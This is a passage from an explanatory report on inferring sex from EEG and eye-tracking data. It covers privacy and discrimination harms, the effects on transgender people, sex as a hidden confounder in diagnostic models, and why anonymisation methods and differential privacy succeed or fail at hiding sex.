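For an ordinary customer with a named account, the argument fails because the company already has a better source and would do better to ignore the EEG. The argument is stronger in a few other situations.

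Some people deliberately withhold their sex by leaving the question blank and registering under a neutral nickname. A company that uses a model to infer it overrides that choice. With no other clue, the company has even odds of guessing correctly, and a 90% accurate model raises them to nine to one.

Datasets often identify research volunteers only by code number. Anyone who downloads a recording could infer the volunteer's sex from it, but this matters only if the researchers removed the sex column, and most leave it in.

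A woman and a man who live together may share a headset under one person's account. The inferred sex then indicates which of them was wearing it, and the company could build a separate record of the partner who never opened an account or agreed to anything. A model that recognises individuals might tell them apart more accurately, but it would first need labelled recordings from both people.

Sex can also help to identify someone. In a list of 10,000 candidates, half of them women, knowing a person's sex for certain rules out 5,000 and provides one bit of information. A 90% accurate inference provides

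1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

out of the 13.3 needed to single out one person. This is little help by itself. But if age and postcode have already reduced the list to one woman and one man, the inferred sex picks the right one nine times out of ten.

### A hundred thousand wrong labels

A model that is 90% accurate mislabels 100,000 of a million users. It will mostly mislabel the same people each time, because longer recordings do little to correct the errors. One badly chosen advertisement does a mislabelled person almost no harm, but a label kept on file for years can affect many decisions, and the person cannot correct it without knowing it exists.

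Errors may also fall more heavily on one sex. In *Biological sex classification with structural MRI data shows increased misclassification*, Flint, Förster and colleagues (2020) trained a model on brain scans from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and tested it on 351 other people. It was 95% accurate overall, but mislabelled 17 of the 148 men and only one of the 203 women.

### Transgender, non-binary and intersex people

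Labelling a transgender woman "male" contradicts her gender and may reveal that she is transgender. Researchers who treat sex assigned at birth as the correct answer will count the label "female" as an error. Both labels are wrong for many non-binary people. Intersex people have sex characteristics that do not fit typical definitions of male or female, so a binary label may misdescribe their bodies.

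No published study appears to have tested an EEG sex classifier on transgender people. The nearest evidence comes from MRI, and it conflicts. In *Accurate sex prediction of cisgender and transgender individuals without brain size bias*, Wiersch, Hamdan and colleagues (2023) trained a model on women and men with similar brain sizes, so that it could not rely on size. They tested it on two groups that included 112 transgender people. The model's prediction matched the sex assigned at birth for 90% and 93% of the transgender participants, compared with 92% and 93% of the cisgender participants. Its output could therefore have revealed that most of the transgender participants were transgender.

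Flint and colleagues' model labelled 14 of 15 cisgender men "male", but 16 of 26 transgender women. It gave that label to seven of the eight who had not started hormone treatment and nine of the 18 who had. Hormones may account for this difference, though the groups are very small. In *Brain Sex in Transgender Women Is Shifted towards Gender Identity*, Kurth, Gaser and colleagues (2022) found a shift towards the female end even in 24 transgender women who had not taken hormones. The findings are compatible, because a scan can shift that way and still fall on the male side of the cut-off.

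Brain size may explain part of the disagreement. Wiersch and colleagues' transgender participants had brain sizes typical of their sex assigned at birth, whereas earlier research had found intermediate sizes. A model that relies on size would mislabel more people in a group with intermediate sizes.

*Brain functional connectivity, but not neuroanatomy, captures the interrelationship* (Metoki, Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) used scans of brain activity from children aged about nine to eleven. Its model was 85% accurate for children whose answers about gender fully matched their sex, and 78% accurate for the rest. The second group included any child who gave less than the highest score on any question, so the result is not about transgender children.

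If skull anatomy explains most of the EEG signal, hormone treatment in adulthood would probably leave it largely intact, and an EEG model would often output the sex assigned at birth. *Sex differences in resting state EEG spectral power* offers limited support. It found no significant link between hormones and EEG power among 26 men whose testosterone levels varied about 3.5-fold, and four significant links, at scattered electrodes, among 31 women. But variation within the usual male range does not show what happens when someone's hormones move into the range of the other sex.

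Sleep may change more. *Influence of sex hormone use on sleep architecture in a transgender cohort* (Morssinkhof, van der Werf and colleagues, 2023) reports on 73 transgender people who used a single-channel EEG headband at home before and three months after starting hormones. Those taking testosterone had an average of 17 minutes more rapid-eye-movement sleep and seven minutes less deep sleep, both closer to the typical male pattern. Those taking feminising hormones showed no significant change. The researchers did not try to classify anyone, and such small changes could have many causes. In principle, though, months of sleep recordings might contain signs of a transition that a single night would not.

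Even an unreliable model could be dangerous if someone used it to look for transgender people. Suppose 5,000 of the million users are transgender women and men, and the model outputs the sex assigned at birth 90% of the time for everyone. Someone who flagged every account whose inferred sex differed from the user's stated gender would flag 4,500 of the transgender users and 99,500 other people. A flag would be almost worthless as proof, because only about 4% of the flagged users would be transgender, but it would put most of the transgender users under suspicion, along with many more people who are not transgender.

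Developers may not know which attribute their model has learned. Herbert and colleagues reviewed 98 studies of people using brain-computer interfaces and found that many did not explain whether "gender" meant biological sex or what participants said about themselves. It is even harder to draw conclusions about intersex people from this research. Flint and colleagues, for example, screened their transgender participants for chromosomal variations such as Klinefelter syndrome.

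### How the harm would happen

| Harm | Example | Must the inference be right? | Must someone act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment | An insurer charges wearers labelled "female" more | No | Yes |
| Exposure | An employer learns that a worker is transgender | Yes, though a false suspicion can also do damage | No, learning it is enough |
| Manipulation | An app adjusts its sales pitch to a supposed weakness | Usually | Yes |
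| Loss of control | A company fills in a field that the user left blank | No | No |

Anti-discrimination law mainly targets unequal treatment, which is also the easiest of these harms to measure, by comparing prices or decisions. Manipulation is less of a concern when only sex is inferred, but it becomes more serious if the same headset also records how the wearer reacts to each version of a sales pitch.

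Wang and Hu present EEG-based gender recognition as a tool for information security and medicine, and Bilalpur and colleagues suggest it for product recommendations. But the studies discussed here tested models on volunteers or patients, and none documents a case in which someone inferred a person's sex from consumer EEG or gaze data and used it against them. The studies were not designed to find such cases, and the people affected might never notice, because customers can see a price without knowing that an inference influenced it. The Canadian government's attempt to identify gay people from their pupils is a precedent, but it concerned a different attribute and did not use consumer devices.

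### Harm without an intruder

A model can also use sex when it wasn't trained to infer it. Jochmann and colleagues warn that sex is a "likely hidden confounder" in models that diagnose illness from EEG. Depression and Alzheimer's disease are more common in women, and Parkinson's disease is more common in men. If a network can detect sex, it can improve its score by treating signs of being female as signs of depression. Their network was far smaller than most diagnostic ones, so they expect almost any network used for EEG to be capable of this.

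One of the datasets in Kwok, Cheong and colleagues (2025), *Machine Learning Fairness for Depression Detection using EEG Data*, shows how large the reward could be. It contains 46 people with depression, 34 of them women, and 75 healthy people, 40 of them women. A model that ignored depression and labelled every woman depressed would have a balanced accuracy of

(34/46 + 35/75) / 2 ≈ 0.60

A model that labelled every woman depressed and every man healthy would miss all 12 depressed men and wrongly diagnose all 40 healthy women. A real model would probably combine a weaker sex signal with genuine signs of depression, so its errors would be less extreme and harder to spot.

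Kwok and colleagues tested depression models on this dataset and two smaller ones, of 58 and 53 people. In all eight combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was similar for women and men by the paper's standard, which allows a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. On a stricter measure that also includes false alarms, seven of the eight fell outside that range. Five methods for correcting the imbalance worked inconsistently.

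These results do not show that the models used sex. In three of the seven failures the ratio was infinite, which happens when one sex has no false alarms, so a few errors could have decided the outcome. The paper also counts it as bias when a model diagnoses depression more often in one sex. Even a perfect model would fail that test, because a larger share of the women than of the men in these datasets had depression.

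A model can also work less well for one sex without using sex as a shortcut. Manjunath, Cheemakurthi and Sathyanarayana (2026), in *Deep Learning Approaches for Sleep Apnea Classification from Polysomnographic EEG Signals*, trained models on 2,410 children to detect disturbed breathing during sleep, then tested them on 575 others. All the models did better on girls, although the girls and boys were similar in age and in how severe their condition was. Disturbed breathing may show more clearly in girls' EEG. Whatever the cause, a clinic using such a model would miss more cases in boys or give them more false alarms.

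EEG can also reduce an imbalance. Amato, Lassi and colleagues (2026), in *EEG recordings during visuo-attentive task reduce sex bias in Alzheimer's disease diagnosis*, studied 19 healthy people and 119 people with subjective cognitive decline, who had noticed their own thinking or memory getting worse. Such decline can precede Alzheimer's disease, but the participants had not been diagnosed with it. The team trained separate models for women and men, first on age, education and test scores alone, and then with 64-channel EEG recorded during an attention task.

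| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AUC without EEG | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| AUC with EEG | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Share of people with decline detected, without EEG | 70% | 49% |
| Share of people with decline detected, with EEG | 67% | 69% |

The imbalance came from the clinical data, and adding EEG largely removed it. The healthy group had only eight women and 11 men, so the figures are imprecise, and the paper's results section gives 0.72 rather than 0.75 for men without EEG. The design also rules out the shortcut that Jochmann and colleagues describe, because a model trained only on women gains nothing from detecting that someone is a woman. The study therefore shows that EEG can help to diagnose women, but it does not show whether a model trained on both sexes would use sex without anyone noticing.

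Correcting a known imbalance is also difficult. Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan (2026), in *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, trained models on MRI, genetic and clinical data from 757 people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. They measured disparate impact, the ratio of the rates at which a model gives a particular result to each sex, which equals 1 when the rates are the same. Their correction changed the ratio from 1.167 to 0.823, which reversed the imbalance and left the ratio slightly further from 1, although they report the change as a reduction in disparity.

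Using sex in a diagnosis can be appropriate. According to *Sex differences in Alzheimer's disease*, a review of brain-imaging research, sex was the second most important predictor in one model for detecting Alzheimer's before symptoms appear, after a well-known gene variant. A doctor can weigh sex openly as a risk factor, but if an EEG score already reflects the patient's sex, the doctor may unknowingly count it twice. As a check, Jochmann and colleagues propose training one model only on women and another only on men, then comparing how well each detects the disease in patients of the same sex.

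### Is the inference itself a wrong?

Suppose a company infers the sex of a user who chose not to state it, stores the label and never uses it. On one view, the company has already wronged the user by taking something they had decided to keep private, just as reading someone's diary wrongs them even if the reader never mentions it. On the other view, the user has no reasonable complaint unless the company uses or discloses the label.

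People constantly infer one another's sex on sight, usually without wronging anyone, which counts against treating every inference as a wrong. Defenders of the stricter view can reply that people in public know what they are showing, whereas someone who puts on an EEG headband to meditate has agreed to share a signal for that purpose and cannot see or control what else it contains. If so, whether an inference wrongs someone depends on what that person could reasonably expect. The same inference might be acceptable in a study that announced it and wrong in a meditation app.

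The harm from the diagnostic models is harder to explain on the stricter view. A network may use sex without producing a label that anyone reads, so nobody has learned a secret, yet a depressed man may still go without treatment. A focus on use accounts for that harm, but not as easily for the harm of a stored label. Thieves may steal the label, or a new owner of the company may find a purpose for it, and by then the user can no longer prevent the inference. So even someone who thinks that only use matters has a reason to object to unnecessary inferences, because each one creates a risk the user did not accept.

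## Why removing identity does not remove sex

Companies and researchers usually protect recordings by removing names. This makes it harder to identify the person recorded, but it leaves the voltages or eye movements unchanged, so a model that infers sex from them works as well as before. Stronger methods also change the recording, but some can hide a person's identity without hiding their sex.

### What happens to the file

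An EEG file typically starts with details such as the person's name, date of birth and sex, followed by a column of voltages for each channel. A gaze file has similar details, then columns for time, gaze direction and sometimes pupil size.

Pseudonymisation means replacing each name with a code, such as P017, and storing the list that links codes to names separately. Anyone with the list can reverse the process. The EEG and eye-tracking data stay the same, and researchers often leave age and sex in the file because they need them for analysis.

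Data is anonymised when nobody can identify the person it describes by any means they are reasonably likely to use. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Union's data-protection regulators, define identifying someone as distinguishing them from other people in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This can be done without a name, so a company that deletes the personal details from a file has not necessarily anonymised it.

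Aggregation combines data from several people, for example into the average beta power of 200 users or a heatmap of where shoppers looked on a page. The company releases the combined result without the individual recordings.

| Method | Name | Recording | Can a model still infer a person's sex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymisation | Replaced by a code | Unchanged | Yes, as well as before |
| Deleting personal details | Gone | Unchanged | Yes, as well as before |
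| Averaging small groups (k-anonymity) | Gone | Replaced by the group's average | Sometimes, depending on who is in the group |
| Aggregating everyone | Gone | Replaced by one overall average | Usually not |

### The recording as an identifier

Someone can use an unnamed recording like a fingerprint to identify a person, but only if they have a reference recording of that person to compare it with.

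In *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics*, Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe (2025) measured how long such a fingerprint lasts, using 6,007 EEG sessions from 345 people. They trained a network on 230 of the people to give similar embeddings to recordings from the same person and different embeddings to recordings from different people. They then tested it on 100 others, comparing one-second samples from later sessions with each person's first session. The network could recognise people it had not been trained on, but only if it had a reference session from them.

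The main measure was the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a recognition system is set to wrongly accept strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. Guessing would give 50%. The rate was 6.7% after one day, 7.6% after a week and 14.3% after a year. People can therefore still be recognised from their EEG for months, but less reliably as time passes.

Averaged over all the later sessions, the error rate was 10.3% with 93 channels. It rose to 13.4% when Fallahi and colleagues used only the electrode positions of an Epoc X, and to 18.2% with those of a Muse 2. These recordings still came from medical-grade equipment, so real consumer headsets might do worse. When the reference and the new recording came from different types of cap, the rate was about 12.5% for two similar caps but 39% to 44% for two that differed more. Very few people in the training data had worn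 both of the dissimilar caps, so more such data might lower the rate. For now, matching recordings from someone's meditation headband and gaming headset could be much harder than matching two sessions with the same device.

Fallahi and colleagues tested whether a recording matched a claimed identity, which is easier than finding its owner among many people. With four seconds of EEG and a threshold that wrongly accepted 0.1% of other people, the system recognised the right person about half the time. Searching recordings from 10,000 other people at that threshold would also return about ten false matches. EEG alone would rarely identify the person recorded, but it could shorten a list of candidates that other information could narrow further.

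Releasing embeddings instead of voltages does not remove the information that identifies a person. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (Tai, 2026) matched up to 95% of EEG segments to the right person among 20 people, using only embeddings from a foundation model. The reference and test segments came from the same recording run, so this result does not show whether the matching would still work after the headset is taken off and put back on.

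Gaze can identify people too. *Privacy-preserving datasets of eye-tracking samples with applications in XR*, by David-John, Butler and Jain, cites earlier systems with identification accuracy as high as 94% and equal error rates as low as 2%. Its own results depended heavily on what people were doing. Among 30 people who performed several viewing tasks with 360-degree videos, a model identified 28%, compared with 3.3% for guessing. Among 43 people who followed animals through sparse virtual scenes, it did no better than chance. These tests used different content for training and testing but did not separate sessions by date, so they do not show how long a person's gaze pattern lasts.

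### How age and gender labels help

Labels that seem harmless can make it much easier to identify someone in a gaze dataset. In a demonstration with 24 people from two public datasets, David-John and colleagues imagined an attacker who knows the target's age and gender and has a separate gaze recording of them doing the same task. The attacker selects everyone in the dataset whose labels match, then uses a gaze model to pick out the target. If only four men are between 18 and 20, the model chooses among four people instead of 24.

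The team then used a common method for protecting tables of personal data, replacing exact ages with ranges so that at least k people shared each combination of age and gender. By itself, this should limit the attacker's success rate to 1/k, or 25% when k is four. But the gaze data were unchanged, and the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time for every value of k. Success fell below 1/k only when the team also altered the gaze data.

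The comparison shows that protecting the labels achieves little if the recording beside them is still distinctive, although it does not show how much the labels and the gaze each contributed. Deleting the gender label would not fully solve the problem either, because an attacker could still try to infer sex from the recording.

### What a heatmap can give away

*Differential Privacy for Eye-Tracking Data* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2019) shows that averaging many people's data does not guarantee privacy, even though the result contains no single person's recording. To make a gaze heatmap, software counts how often each viewer looked at each point on the screen, averages these counts across viewers and blurs the result. Because the blurring is reversible, Liu and colleagues treat the heatmap as no more private than the unblurred average.

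If Gᵢ is the map of viewer i and G is the average over n viewers, someone who has the average and everyone else's maps can recover the missing one:

Gᵢ = nG − (sum of the other n − 1 maps)

Suppose five people looked at a face in an advertisement an average of six times each, which makes 30 looks in total. If four of them looked 5, 7, 4 and 6 times, the fifth must have looked 8 times. Repeating this subtraction for every point on the screen gives the fifth person's complete gaze map, from which a model could try to infer their sex.

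Liu and colleagues deliberately assumed the worst case, in which the attacker has every other viewer's data. Few attackers will, but two overlapping averages can have the same effect. If a company publishes one heatmap for all the employees in a test and another for all except the newest, subtracting one total from the other reveals where the newest employee looked. Liu and colleagues show that averaging a random selection of viewers does not guarantee privacy either. Adding enough random noise can, which is the basis of differential privacy.

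An average can also reveal the sex of someone whose data it includes. The EDPB warns that detecting a person's data in a dataset can, on its own, reveal something about them, such as that they belong to a rowing club. Similarly, anyone who can tell that a particular person contributed to a heatmap labelled "female users" learns that person's sex.

### k-anonymity

A dataset is k-anonymous if nobody can link a record to the right person with a probability above 1/k. David-John, Butler and Jain (2022), in *For Your Eyes Only*, achieve this for gaze measurements such as the duration of fixations and the speed of saccades:

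1. Choose k, the number of people who should be indistinguishable, such as five.
2. Divide everyone who did the same task into random groups of five.
3. Put each person's measurements in the order in which they occurred. If someone has fewer than the others, repeat their last set of measurements to fill the gap.
4. Average the first set of measurements across the group, then the second, and so on.
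5. Replace each person's measurements with these averages, so that the group has five identical records.

An attacker who matches a target to the correct group still has to choose among five identical records. The team tested this method on seven virtual-reality datasets of 13 to 130 people each. With k = 8, re-identification fell to chance. Models trained on one of the altered datasets could still recognise, with at least 72% accuracy, which type of document someone was reading.

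Anonymisation can reduce the data's usefulness more when an app needs the gaze positions themselves. In the later paper, David-John and colleagues applied a version of the method to gaze positions from the 30 people who watched videos. With k = 2, re-identification fell from 28% to 9.7%, but the accuracy of recognising which of four activities people were doing fell from 83% to 62%. With k = 8, activity-recognition accuracy fell to 29%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

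### Five indistinguishable women

k-anonymity limits how well an attacker can pick out a person's record, but places no limit on what all the records in a group have in common. Suppose a random group of five consists entirely of women:

| Participant | Sex | Average fixation before (milliseconds) | Average fixation released (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Female | 210 | 245 |
| B | Female | 260 | 245 |
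| C | Female | 240 | 245 |
| D | Female | 280 | 245 |
| E | Female | 235 | 245 |

The company removes the letters and releases five identical records. Someone has a separate gaze recording of participant C, whom they know only by a nickname, and matches it to this group. They have a one-in-five chance of picking C's record, which is the most that k-anonymity allows here. But all five records list the participant's sex as female, so that person learns C's sex with certainty.

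Deleting the sex column may not be enough, because averaging can make a sex signal clearer. The peculiarities of individual women partly cancel out, while whatever the women have in common remains. If the averages for women and men are d standard deviations apart, the gap for groups of five people of the same sex is d√5, measured against the smaller spread of the group averages. The 65% accuracy that Haria and colleagues achieved with gaze corresponds to d ≈ 0.77 if it came from a single bell-shaped measurement. With groups of five, the accuracy would be

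Φ(0.77 × √5 / 2) ≈ 0.81

This applies only when everyone in the group has the same sex. In a large dataset with equal numbers of women and men, about one in 16 random groups of five would be single-sex. But in three out of eight groups, at least four of the five people would share a sex, so an attacker who identified a person's group and knew how many women and men it contained could guess that person's sex with at least 80% accuracy.

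A company could instead put two women and two men in every group. The labels would then give each member even odds of being a woman or a man, and the group's average would no longer lean towards either sex. But the company would need to know everyone's sex to form the groups, and balancing them by sex would not hide age or a diagnosis.

### Plausible deniability

Releasing several copies of the same record makes a dataset less useful, for instance to someone studying how eye movements vary. Plausible deniability instead uses synthetic data. A model generates an artificial record from a real one, and the company releases it only if at least k − 1 other real records could plausibly have produced it.

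A second parameter, γ (gamma), defines "plausibly". For any two of the k real records, the probabilities that they would produce the artificial one must be within a factor of γ of each other, so a γ closer to 1 makes the test stricter. For example, if k is 4 and γ is 2, an artificial saccade might have a probability of 0.008 of being produced from its true source and 0.006, 0.007 and 0.010 from three other records. The largest probability is about 1.7 times the smallest, so the saccade passes.

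The original version counts records, so all k could come from the same person, which would do little to hide that person's identity. David-John and colleagues therefore count people instead. On the 30-person video dataset, their method reduced re-identification from 28% to between 9% and 15%, depending on the settings, while activity recognition remained about 72% accurate. For that task, it balanced privacy and accuracy better than k-anonymity, although k-anonymity did better for predicting where someone would look next.

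Plausible deniability has the same weakness. If all four people who could have produced a record are women, an attacker cannot tell which of them did, but any sex signal they share may survive in the artificial data. Both methods are designed to prevent re-identification, and David-John and colleagues did not test whether either made sex harder to infer. They note that differential privacy can also protect against inferences about gender and age.

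### Linkage without sex, and sex without linkage

Suppose someone records their EEG once for a study and never wears a headset again, and the researchers delete every personal detail. Without another recording of that person to compare, nobody can link the file to them through its signal. But a model trained on other people's EEG can often still infer the person's sex from the file.

A recording can also identify its owner without revealing their sex. If a company gave each headset a random serial number and attached it to every recording, the number would link all of one owner's sessions but contain no information about sex. A biological signal could come close to this if it differed greatly between individuals but hardly at all between women and men on average. Removing all information about sex from a recording would still leave most of its identifying information, because sex provides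 at most one bit.

The risks of identifying someone and inferring their sex are not completely independent. If a recording is linked to a named account, someone may be able to look up the person's sex. And a method that made everyone's records identical would remove sex along with every other difference between people. But less extreme methods can reduce one risk without reducing the other. The EDPB's draft tests for linkage and inference separately. According to the law firm William Fry's summary, a dataset passes the linkage test if nobody can match a record "with certainty or high likelihood" to the same person's record in another dataset. Passing that test would not stop someone from inferring sex from the record.

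The clearest evidence comes from brain scans. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*, compared embeddings from five pretrained models. One of their datasets had repeated scans of 150 older people, some with Alzheimer's disease. To test linkage, they checked whether each scan's closest match by embedding came from the same person (0.7% by chance). To test sex inference, they trained a classifier on some of the people and tested it on others.

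| Model | Scans linked to the right person | Balanced accuracy for sex |
|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 92% | 68% |
| DINO-ViT | 82% | 79% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 66% | 70% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 58% | 91% |
| SAM-Med3D | 14% | 86% |

A hospital that chose the model with the lowest linkage rate would pick SAM-Med3D, whose embeddings gave the second-highest accuracy for sex. AnatCL's embeddings linked the most scans but gave the lowest accuracy for sex. Five models are too few to conclude that one risk generally falls as the other rises, and these models differ in design, training data and how the scans are prepared. AnatCL, for example, first warps each brain to fit a standard template, which may remove size differences that would help to infer sex. Bajar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

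MRI requires a hospital scanner, so these percentages do not carry over to consumer headbands or eye trackers. Tai provides a partial comparison for EEG, using embeddings from three foundation models. The most successful attacks linked 95% of segments to the right person for BIOT, 76% for LaBraM and 65% for EEGPT. Tai also tested how well an attacker could recover the strength of different frequencies in the original EEG of people who were absent from the attacker's training data. On a measure where zero means the attacker did no better than with meaningless embeddings, the scores were 0.40 for BIOT, 0.28 for LaBraM and 0.39 for EEGPT. EEGPT's embeddings were much harder to link to a person than BIOT's but revealed almost as much about the original signal.

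In Tai, adding random noise to the embeddings made people harder to link, but an attacker could still recover frequency information even when the noise was strong. Tai did not test whether sex could be inferred, though some earlier models inferred it from the strength of particular frequencies.

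## Hiding sex while keeping the data useful

A recording can still reveal a person's sex after their identity is hidden, so hiding sex requires separate methods. These methods limit or alter the data that leaves the device, and the challenge is to preserve what the wearer wanted measured, such as sleep or concentration. Several published defences bring the accuracy of inferring sex close to chance. Of those discussed here, only defences for gaze have clearly been tested on people absent from the training data, and that test involved just 20 people.

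### Encryption and on-device processing

Encryption scrambles a recording so that only someone with the key can read it. It keeps out eavesdroppers and thieves, but the company that runs a sleep app has the key. Once its server decrypts a recording to compute a sleep score, the company can also run a sex classifier on the same data.

Two more elaborate methods keep raw recordings out of the company's hands. In federated learning, each user's device trains a model on its own recordings and shares only the changes to the model. In secure multiparty computation, several computers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the whole input. Gomasta and colleagues point out that such methods protect EEG during storage, sharing or training, but do not limit what someone can infer from the features or embeddings that a finished system is designed to output.

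The protection from on-device processing depends on how much data the device sends. If a headset sends only one focus score a minute, the recipient can infer little about the wearer. If it sends 17 numbers for every stretch of signal, like the unprotected features that NeuroPriv starts from, it also passes on much of the information about the wearer. Running only the first layers of a neural network on the device may not help much either. Gomasta and colleagues cite earlier work in which the output of such layers remained highly correlated with the raw signal.

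Software that processes the signal on the device can still infer the wearer's sex and send the result as a single bit. Local processing therefore helps only if the wearer, or a platform the wearer trusts, controls what an app may calculate from the signal and what it may send.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one piece of data can affect what others see. Let M be a method that adds random noise to its input, and let D and D′ be two inputs that differ in one element. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

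Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The designer chooses ε. When ε is close to zero, each possible output has almost the same probability for both inputs, so the output reveals little about which input was used. A smaller ε requires more noise.

The protection this gives depends on what counts as an element. In central differential privacy, D is a dataset of many people and D′ is the same dataset with one person added or removed. A trusted organisation holds the raw data and publishes noisy averages or a trained model, from which outsiders cannot tell with confidence whether any particular person took part. In local differential privacy, D is one person's recording and D′ is anyone else's. The device adds noise before sending anything, so even the company receives only a noisy version.

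Local differential privacy limits how well anyone can infer sex from a release. Suppose the wearer is equally likely to be female or male, and the recipient sees an output o. The output is at most e^ε times as probable for one sex as for the other, so by Bayes' rule

Pr(female | o) = Pr(o | female) / (Pr(o | female) + Pr(o | male)) ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The same limit applies to "male". Elfares, Reisert and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze3P*, derive it for any choice between two equally likely inputs.

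| ε | Highest possible accuracy for sex |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

These ceilings hold for any classifier, however much data its developer has. They could be reached if a device sent only the wearer's sex and gave the true answer with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), because the recipient would then be right exactly that often. Accuracy on a noisy EEG recording would usually be lower, but at ε = 4 the guarantee alone rules out only accuracies above about 98%.

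The guarantee limits only what the release adds to what the recipient already knows. At ε = 1, someone who is 90% sure of a customer's sex from the customer's name could become up to 96% sure.

Repeated releases weaken the guarantee because their ε values add up. If a device sends a fresh noisy answer about the wearer's sex every day at ε = 1, each answer has a 73% chance of being right, but the majority answer after 31 days has a more than 99% chance. This matters particularly for sex because it is normally the same in every recording a person makes.

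### Why protecting the dataset does not protect a stranger

Central differential privacy does not stop a company from building a sex classifier. If the company trains one on 1,000 people, the noise hides whether any one of them took part, but the model can still learn a pattern shared by most of the women because that pattern does not depend on any one woman. The company can then apply the model to the unaltered recording of someone who was never in the dataset. This does not breach the guarantee, which only limits how much including or excluding one person's data can change the results. Participants get no more protection from this inference than outsiders do, since the model could infer a participant's sex about as well if she had stayed out of the study.

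Tai provides an example with sleep instead of sex. The method limited how much each training example could influence a classifier and added noise to every update. Trained on eight people and tested on five others, the classifier distinguished sleep from waking with these balanced accuracies:

| ε for the training data | Balanced accuracy on unseen people |
|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.912 |
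| 8 | 0.911 |
| 4 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.642 |

At ε = 4, the training examples were formally protected, but the classifier still worked almost as well on new people as before. Performance dropped at ε = 1 because the training added too much noise for such a small dataset. In a dataset of thousands, each person has less influence on the result, so a model can usually be trained at a smaller ε and still perform well.

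### Noise on gaze measurements

Hiding a person's sex requires adding noise to that person's own data. Steil and colleagues did this with their 20 participants, who read in virtual reality. They first surveyed 124 people online, most of whom objected to services inferring their gender, race, identity or sexual preference from eye tracking. Respondents were more willing to share summary statistics than fixations or gaze paths, so the team added noise to 52 summary measurements.

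The researchers scaled the noise on each measurement to the full range observed across participants, so that the noise would mask even an unusually slow reader's data. They also kept only one time window in ten, which reduced the amount of noise needed. The data had to remain useful for identifying which of three types of document someone was reading.

Steil and colleagues tested classifiers that an attacker might train on either clean or noisy recordings. With noisy training data at ε = 15, accuracy for sex fell almost to the chance level of 54%, while accuracy for document type was about 55%, where chance was 33%. With clean training data at ε = 20, accuracy for sex was below chance, and accuracy for document type was still about 70%.

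The test was fair in that the attacker could adapt to the noise and the person being tested was never in the training data. But at ε = 15 the formal guarantee allows accuracy above 99.9999%, so it does not explain the protection. The results show only that one type of classifier failed. The drop in accuracy was also small in absolute terms. A later paper reports about 70% accuracy on the unprotected data, so with the noise the attacker got roughly three fewer answers right out of every 20.

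### Why noise averages out

Adding independent noise to each sample works poorly when the samples are nearly the same. If a measurement stays constant and each of n readings gets its own noise with standard deviation σ, the average of the readings has noise of only

σ / √n

Averaging 100 readings leaves a tenth of the noise. Steil and colleagues recommended summary measurements over raw gaze positions because smoothing would easily remove the noise from raw positions. But their summaries came from 30-second windows that started half a second apart, so neighbouring windows shared 29.5 seconds of data. Keeping only every tenth window still leaves an overlap of 25 seconds.

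Bozkir, Günlü and colleagues (2021), in *Differential privacy for eye tracking with temporal correlations*, show that many of these measurements are strongly correlated over time, which makes the real loss of privacy larger than the stated ε. They tried three remedies:

- Whole-recording noise: describe the recording as a sum of slow and fast waves, add noise to some of the slowest and discard the rest.
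- Chunk noise: cut the recording into short chunks and do the same within each.
- Difference noise: within each chunk, first replace every value with its change from the previous one, because changes are much less correlated than the values themselves.

They used the same 20 readers and trained four types of classifier on the protected data. The highest accuracies were as follows, with chunks of 32 samples for chunk noise and 128 for difference noise:

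| Method | Stated ε | Document type (guessing: 33%) | Sex (guessing: about 50%) | Identity (guessing: 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-recording noise | 0.48 | 87% | 44% | 100% |
| Whole-recording noise | 48 | 88% | 44% | 100% |
| Chunk noise | 0.48 | 45% | 26% | 44% |
| Chunk noise | 48 | 71% | 67% | 92% |
| Difference noise | 0.48 | 64% | 35% | 28% |
| Difference noise | 48 | 60% | 34% | 25% |

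For sex, the training data again excluded the person being tested. Each prediction was a majority vote over many time windows, so if a classifier is right in slightly fewer than half the windows, the vote is nearly always wrong. Scores well below 50% therefore don't indicate extra protection. Chunk noise at ε = 48 did not hide sex, since accuracy was 67%, close to that on unprotected data.

Adding noise to the whole recording hid people's sex but left everyone identifiable. The noise itself may have made them identifiable. The attacker trained on the first half of each protected recording and tested on the second, and noise added to slow waves runs through both halves, so the attacker could have matched the halves by their noise.

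The 87% for document type is also suspicious, because it barely changed when ε rose a hundredfold. A higher ε means less noise, which should have helped a classifier that relied on gaze. Bozkir and colleagues chose the number of waves to keep for each document type separately, so the classifier may have recognised the type from that processing. In that case, the protected recordings are less useful than they appear.

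Difference noise gave the best balance of privacy and usefulness, but its stated ε understates the formal privacy loss. Recovering the values requires adding up the noisy changes, and the ε values of those changes add up too. Bozkir and colleagues acknowledge that the total ε could become very large with long chunks.

### Moving the gaze point in real time

Games and menus need live gaze positions rather than summaries. *Kaleido*, by Li, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, describes a software layer that sits between the eye tracker and an app and shifts the reported gaze point by a random amount. While the gaze stays in roughly the same place, the layer repeats its last noisy point, which uses less of the privacy budget than generating a new one.

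Its guarantee depends on a radius and a time window as well as ε. If two gaze paths differ only within one window, and never by more than the radius, the app cannot reliably tell them apart. With a radius about as large as a face on the screen, the app could not reliably tell within one window whether someone looked more at the left eye or the right, which was one of the small differences between women and men in the Science Museum data.

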